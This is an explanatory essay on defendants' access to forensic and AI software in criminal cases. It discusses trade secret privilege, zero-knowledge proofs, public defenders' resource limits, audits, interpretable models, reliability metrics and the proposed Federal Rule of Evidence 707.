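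*United States v. Budziak* suggests that courts can arrange supervised access. The FBI claimed the privilege for a monitoring program even though it had lost the source code and failed to track copies held by a contractor and its departing staff. After an appeals court ruled for the defendant, the trial judge ordered the FBI to let the defense examine the program on an FBI computer with an agent present. Such supervision protects the secret well, but it may let the government see what the defense is testing.

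Contracts can also show how much secrecy police had reason to expect. Grayshift, which sells phone-hacking tools to police, states in its contracts that disclosure under a court order is not a breach, so Wexler concludes that the privilege should not apply to its tools. Its competitor Cellebrite promises to refuse most court-ordered disclosure, which gives police a better claim to the privilege. But a judge might still order disclosure if they could write a protective order stricter than the contract.

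Police could respond to Wexler's rule by keeping every method under tight security, whether or not it needs protection. She answers that careful handling would be necessary for a privilege claim but would not guarantee its success. Security also limits who can use a tool and makes it harder to share with other agencies, so police have little reason to impose it on a method that would work just as well if everyone knew about it. Wexler concedes that officers hiding misconduct are the hardest case for her proposal, because they gain so much from secrecy.

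Her rule also has to deal with risks that add up over many cases. If 10,000 officers can use a tool, giving one more expert access adds almost no risk. But if only thirty people know about a tool, disclosing it to a different expert in each of fifty cases would more than double that number, even if every protective order was as strict as the police's own rules. A judge would need to consider how many people had access as well as what they had promised.

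### Zero-knowledge proofs

Wexler has worked with computer scientists on using zero-knowledge proofs as an alternative to disclosure for software that has to stay hidden. A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical way to convince someone that a statement about secret information is true without revealing the information. For example, a person could prove that she is an adult without giving her name or date of birth. Goldwasser, one of Wexler's co-authors, helped invent the technique in 1985.

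Bamberger and colleagues explain one version that begins with a commitment, which works like a locked box. Applied to police software, it would start with the police putting the program, m, and a random number, r, through a public formula:

c = COM(m, r)

The police would give the result, c, to the defense. Nobody can work out the program from c, and the police cannot feasibly find a different program that produces the same c, so they cannot switch programs later. Both sides then agree on a statement about the program and a procedure for checking it. The formula that produces c lets the defense expert carry out each step of the check on the locked values. At the end, the police reveal a key that opens only the final answer, which shows the expert whether the statement passed.

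In *Using Zero-Knowledge to Reconcile Law Enforcement Secrecy and Fair Trial Rights* (2022), Dor Bitan, Canetti, Goldwasser and Wexler applied the idea to real cases in which police collected evidence with a modified file-sharing program. They built a prototype of a mechanism that police could add to such software. A defense expert could then challenge what the police said about the program and verify their answers while the program stayed hidden.

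Bamberger and colleagues describe how the technique might work for a DNA program like FST, if there were a legitimate reason to keep it secret. The regulator would digitally sign the version it had approved, and prosecutors could later prove that the laboratory had used that version. This check could have exposed the change New York's laboratory made to FST in 2011, if the regulator had defined the approved program precisely enough. Bamberger and colleagues also suggest that an algorithm's accuracy on a particular dataset might be relatively simple to prove. If so, a company could in principle prove its program's error rate on samples the defense had chosen.

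But a zero-knowledge proof addresses only the question both sides specified in advance. It would not have led anyone to FST's rule for discarding data unless they already knew to ask about it. Bamberger and colleagues acknowledge that limited disclosure can prevent unexpected discoveries and make mistakes harder to find. The proof also cannot establish that the program in the locked box is the one the police ran, so a court would need some other guarantee, such as an outside auditor. Even proof that the police ran the approved version would not show that its method is sound.

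Police would have to build the mechanism into their software beforehand, so it offers little help with evidence they have already collected. Bamberger and colleagues also warn that easily produced proofs could encourage people to withhold information they could safely have disclosed. The defense would be worse off if a court accepted a proof when a protective order would have been enough.

### Experts and money

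A right to see software is of little use to a lawyer who does not know that police used it or who has nobody to examine it. Jin and Salehi heard about both problems in interviews with 17 people between December 2022 and August 2023. Thirteen were public defenders, and the other four worked with defenders on technology or forensics. The researchers recruited them through a national mailing list and existing contacts, and did not interview judges, prosecutors, laboratories or developers. The study therefore shows what kinds of obstacles defenders report, but not how common they are.

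Several participants believed that police had deliberately hidden their use of face recognition, for instance by mentioning only that an eyewitness had identified the client. In DNA cases, the laboratory's report might not name the software, so a lawyer would have to recognize it from the wording of a statistic. Other information did not exist, so the defense could not get it even under a protective order. One participant asked a company for its bug reports and learned that it had none. Another said that police using face recognition were required to keep only the first eight of about 200 results.

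Participants also said that when they came close to mounting a serious challenge, prosecutors or the company often withdrew the evidence, or prosecutors offered a better plea deal. Defense lawyers have a duty to take the best outcome for their client, but the lawyers then learned nothing about the software's reliability that they could use for the next client.

All the public defenders in the study considered expert witnesses crucial. But many people with the right skills work for software companies or the government, and the few independent experts are overworked. In one defender's area, the court didn't pay experts until the end of a case, which deterred many. A defense lawyer can ask the laboratory to rerun the software with different assumptions, but some laboratories told prosecutors about such requests, which can reveal the defense's strategy.

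Some better-funded offices have hired their own technical experts, and one defender called the difference "night and day". Other offices rely on lawyers who know enough about the technology to translate between their colleagues and the experts, sometimes on top of their regular job. Jin and Salehi recommend tools that help defenders and technical experts collaborate and share skills. Offices could also share ready-made documents and test data. For example, an affidavit explaining why the defense needs the executable would require few changes between cases, and a shared library of test samples would save each expert from assembling a new one.

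Many lawyers would have little time to use this help. Jin and Salehi cite a national survey in which almost three quarters of county public defender offices exceeded the recommended maximum of 150 felonies or 400 misdemeanors per lawyer each year. A 2019 report described New Orleans defenders who each handled as many as 19,000 misdemeanors in a year, which left about seven minutes per client.

Access alone is therefore unlikely to help a defendant whose lawyer has neither the time nor the money to use it. It could still help indirectly, because a fault that one well-funded office finds may matter in every case that used the same program. Wexler notes that a judge's conclusions about a method can be public even when the method stays secret.

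But protective orders, her main remedy, make this kind of sharing harder. They can restrict the information to a single case and require the expert to return or destroy it afterward. Judge Caproni's order covered FST's code for more than a year. Wexler acknowledges that protective orders can keep useful evidence from defendants in other cases. She argues that courts should settle the privilege claim first and then decide separately whether to lift the order. That later decision may matter more than the earlier one to defendants who cannot afford their own expert.

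Abebe and colleagues, who developed the test, noted in their 2022 poster that lawyers for poor defendants face a variety of barriers to using it, and that other ways of ensuring rigorous evaluation might be more appropriate. After the interviews, Jin and Salehi concluded that the lack of independent testing leaves public defenders with the burden of assessing the software. They called for rigorous, independent evaluation before anyone uses the software in a criminal case.

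## How defense testing compares with audits, interpretable models and court rules

In her 2024 Senate testimony, Wexler also asked Congress to require the independent evaluation that Jin and Salehi called for, and to end the trade secret privilege. Defense testing starts only after police have accused someone, and it helps only defendants whose lawyers can carry it out. Other safeguards can work earlier or reach more people. *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence*, a 2024 book chapter, treats safeguards before use, access to the evidence and the chance to contest it as separate rights, so a government that satisfied one would still have to satisfy the others.

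### Independent audits

An independent audit is an evaluation by people who have no stake in the result and no role in the case. Wexler told the Senate that vendors should have to give independent researchers access to AI tools used in criminal cases. She suggested that Congress let police spend federal grants only on systems whose vendors agree to this. She called this "far more modest and practical" than requiring all such software to be open source or having judges exclude it.

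Her testimony cited a 2020 report by the Government Accountability Office, which found that developers and law enforcement agencies had carried out most studies of probabilistic genotyping software. For example, Abebe and colleagues looked at the eight TrueAllele validation studies listed in a review by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Mark Perlin, the chief executive of TrueAllele's developer, Cybergenetics, coauthored seven of them. The eighth thanked him and two of his employees for their guidance and comments. The people choosing the test samples had a financial interest in good results, though this does not show that any of the results is wrong, and a developer may understand the program better than anyone else.

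Wexler and other Berkeley researchers asked to buy a research license for TrueAllele so they could study it independently. On March 24, 2021, Cybergenetics replied that it "does not provide research licenses." Its representatives had testified for years that the program was subject to peer review. Journal reviewers normally read a manuscript without running the software, so a program can pass peer review many times without any outsider testing it. The refusal helps explain why so few independent studies exist, though it is not evidence that TrueAllele is inaccurate. Outsiders without a license can still learn from laboratories' reports, as Jin and colleagues did with STRmix, but reports cannot show how a program performs on samples that nobody tested.

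An audit can find a fault before police use a tool on anyone, and its findings are available to a defendant who pleads guilty within weeks or has no expert. Its main weakness is that the auditor must choose test cases without knowing which crimes will follow. Abebe and colleagues point out that this problem remains even if the auditor is completely independent. An audit also covers only one version of a program. New York's laboratory changed FST after a state panel had approved it, and an audit of the approved version would not have found a function that programmers added later. A study of accuracy also would not reveal that police had used a tool without a warrant, which is among the things Wexler wants defendants to be able to expose.

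Abebe and colleagues call independent audit and oversight bodies "essential", but argue that committees charged with neutral evaluation are "not ideally situated" to run adversarial stress tests. Public defenders already have a duty to fight for the accused, so Abebe and colleagues want governments to pay for technical staff in defenders' offices. Their model is the Digital Forensics Unit of the Legal Aid Society in New York, where technologists and lawyers work together. They also hope that auditors who work for defenders will be harder for the industry to influence.

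This argument is about roles, and the paper does not compare how well neutral and adversarial testers perform. A neutral laboratory could be told to look for a tool's worst results, as companies hire outsiders to attack their own computer systems. Jurors might also trust its findings more than those of an expert whose side chose the test groups and the passing mark. The defense's more lasting advantage is that it knows the facts of the case. The two kinds of testing could share data if auditors published large sets of samples with known answers and defense experts selected the ones that resemble their client's.

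Audits could replace defense testing if judges accepted them as a reason to refuse the defense access to software. Andrea Roth, whose work on machine testimony Wexler credits, told a federal rules committee in April 2024 that the opposing party's lack of access would be less worrying if bodies such as NIST could audit the software. Roth also wanted the rules to provide for access, so she was not proposing audits as a substitute. A judge looking for a reason to protect a vendor's secrets might still treat them as one. Wexler avoids this problem in her testimony by asking for both audits and defense testing.

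### Interpretable models

Auditors and defense experts can both test a program that nobody understands. In *The Right to a Glass Box* (2024), law professor Brandon Garrett and computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, both at Duke University, argue that criminal defendants need more than testing and should have a right to "glass box" AI, meaning models whose workings people can fully follow. A black box is a model that is too complex to follow or that its developer keeps secret.

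Much of Garrett and Rudin's argument concerns accuracy. They point to computer science research in which interpretable models are as accurate as black boxes or more so. They call it a myth that complex models perform better, a common assumption that makes judges and legislators reluctant to insist on simpler ones. If they are right, the government loses no accuracy by using a model that lawyers and jurors can understand. They would therefore presume in favor of glass box AI and make the government justify any exception.

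Their claim about accuracy is easier to accept for some tools than others. A risk score may use a few facts about a person, such as age and past arrests, and someone can check how each fact affects the total. Face recognition starts from thousands of pixels that mean little individually, so it is harder to say what a full explanation would look like.

Glenn Rodríguez's parole case shows what interpretability can add. He had to compare his results with those of other prisoners to learn how much one wrong answer could matter. A score sheet that listed the points for each answer would have shown him this immediately. An error rate would have helped him much less, because the mistake was in his own form, and a program that is accurate on average and works as designed can still score one person using wrong data.

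Testing is still necessary even when people understand a model. EuroForMix had a serious fault even though its code was public, and FST discarded data in a way not described in its published method. An explanation of how a model is supposed to work is useful only if the program works that way, and testing is one way to check.

The 2022 test needs only a tool's inputs and outputs, so it works on a glass box or a black box. Wexler did not ask the Senate for interpretable models, but nothing in the test conflicts with them. An expert who can see how a model reaches its answers can better predict which samples might make it fail. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice, in *Input Regarding AI and Criminal Justice* (2024), favored requiring both independent testing and interpretability.

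### Minimum scores and measures of reliability

Wexler (2026), in *Metrics Not Thresholds*, advises regulators against requiring a tool to reach a minimum score before police or prosecutors use it. Drawing on US evidence law, she argues that regulators should instead require or encourage measures of reliability that are clear to the people making decisions with the tool.

A practical reason for this advice is that a minimum score reduces a detailed result to a yes or no, and the yes may sound more reassuring than it should. The invented DNA program described earlier is wrong in 1% of all tests but in 15% of tests on samples like the defendant's. Its overall error rate would easily meet an official limit of 5%. A jury told that the program had met the government's standard would know less than one told both error rates. The advice also fits the leniency of the rules of evidence.

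Someone can consistently oppose a regulator's threshold and support the 2022 test, in which the defense sets a passing mark. A regulator's threshold would be fixed in advance and would decide whether anyone could use the tool, while the defense's mark applies to a single case, and a judge or jury can reject it.

The two proposals are less compatible on how to report the result. Abebe and colleagues chose pass or fail partly because judges and juries must decide whether a tool is valid in a particular case. They also suggest an alternative, reporting the tool's worst performance, which is closer to Wexler's 2026 position. A defense expert could combine the two proposals by telling the jury the error rate for each group and then explaining why those rates are too high.

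Measures of reliability help less when the person reading them has little reason to be cautious. A detective with a face recognition match and no other leads may pursue the match despite a published error rate, and a judge may never review that decision. Requiring a minimum score would at least keep the detective from using the worst tools. That seems to be the best argument for thresholds, and it is strongest for tools that police use only to generate leads.

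In court, Wexler's approach depends on whether jurors make good use of what they hear. *Battling to a Draw*, a 2021 study by Gregory Mitchell and Brandon Garrett, tested mock jurors with fingerprint evidence and found that a defense expert's rebuttal could neutralize the prosecution's evidence. This is encouraging for defense testing because it suggests that jurors do not simply defer to the first expert they hear. But neutralizing evidence is desirable only when the evidence is weak, and a human examiner's fingerprint comparison is quite different from a likelihood ratio of 66 million. The finding also applies only when the defense has an expert, and many defendants do not have one.

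### Court rules and the proposed Rule 707

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires expert testimony to be reliable, and it covers AI output that an expert relies on. The rule does not clearly apply when the output reaches the jury through a written certification or through a witness who ran the program without knowing how it works. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) reproduces legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin's example of a police officer testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator, which no rule squarely prevents.

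The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, a group of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the federal rules, has been studying this gap since 2023. Wexler spoke about deepfakes, convincing fakes made with AI, at its symposium on April 19, 2024. According to the committee's *Minutes of the Meeting of April 19, 2024* (2024), she argued that courts had long experience with forgery and did not need new rules for it, although one rule on identifying voices might need changing. The minutes record no view from her on Rule 707, the committee's proposal for AI output.

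The committee's discussion that day was closer to her work on defense testing. One member had concluded from the symposium that the most helpful protection would be to let the opposing party test the AI. The chair, Judge Patrick Schiltz, replied that trade secrets often prevent testing, so a requirement to allow it could exclude crucial evidence such as DNA results. Another member thought it might be appropriate to exclude the evidence if no testing was possible.

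Another member said that judges already had the tools they needed. She described a case in which a city medical examiner refused to hand over the source code for DNA evidence and the judge ordered the examiner to produce it under a protective order. The details match the FST case, and Judge Valerie Caproni, who issued the order in that case, was a member of the committee. The speaker expected private companies to hand over their code too if the evidence would otherwise be excluded. The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, answered that most trial judges do not require source code, and that an amendment might prompt more of them to do so. His answer is consistent with how most judges had treated FST.

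In August 2025, the committee published for comment a version of Rule 707 that would have applied Rule 702's reliability standards to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. It had received 59 written comments by the February 2026 deadline (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

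Many critics thought the term "machine-generated" in the proposed rule was far too broad. Others feared that the rule would show lawyers how to get AI evidence admitted without an expert. The Washington Legal Foundation argues in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) that the text would probably encourage unreliable evidence. The Justice Department wrote that the rule "would serve little purpose" because existing rules already cover the problem, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

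Critics and supporters also disagreed about whether the problem exists yet. The Justice Department told the committee in May 2026 that it had not yet appeared in court. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, said that defenders were already seeing such evidence. She distinguished software that copies a phone's contents, which may not need an expert, from an AI tool that searches the copy for patterns or relationships. Roth added that a judge could currently admit the AI tool's results through an ordinary witness without any check under Rule 702. The defenders' account deserves some weight because they see evidence in cases that end in a plea and never produce a ruling, but neither side said how many cases have involved such evidence.

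The committee considered three redrafts in May 2026 and preferred the middle one. That draft would replace "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence" and ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation studies. The party offering the evidence would have to give the other side reasonable notice, which would help defense lawyers who now have to guess whether police used AI.

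A draft note to the rule lists questions for judges, and several resemble Wexler's concerns. The judge would consider whether anyone had validated the system in circumstances sufficiently similar to the case, and whether evaluators independent of the developer had examined it. The judge would also consider whether those evaluators and the opposing party had access to the system, for example through "meaningfully available research licenses". A reply like Cybergenetics's in 2021 would count against a vendor. But the judge would only weigh these factors, and the draft does not give the defense a right to a working copy.

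Under the note, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that the method has not been shown to be reliable. The party offering the evidence can overcome this with both proof of a low error rate, for instance from validation studies, and an expert who explains how the system was trained. Garrett and Rudin would put a heavier burden on the government. Under the committee's approach, it matters a great deal whether the error rate comes from samples like the defendant's, which the 2022 test was designed to check.

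Even if adopted, the rule would leave out much of the evidence that worries Wexler. DNA results normally come in through an analyst who testifies as an expert, so Rule 702 already governs them. Face recognition that police use only to find a suspect may never be offered at trial. The redraft could also let jurors hear AI output with no expert present, because the expert might appear only before the judge. LCJ, a group that works on civil litigation rules, asks in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* whether anyone can meaningfully test such evidence at trial without an expert to cross-examine. Admissibility rules can exclude unreliable evidence, but the defense often has to supply the proof that it is unreliable. Wexler and her coauthors see an admissibility hearing as one place to use a defense test.

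On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to send the redraft for public comment yet and scheduled a discussion of it with technical experts and practicing lawyers for October. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that no version could take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider project on AI rules.
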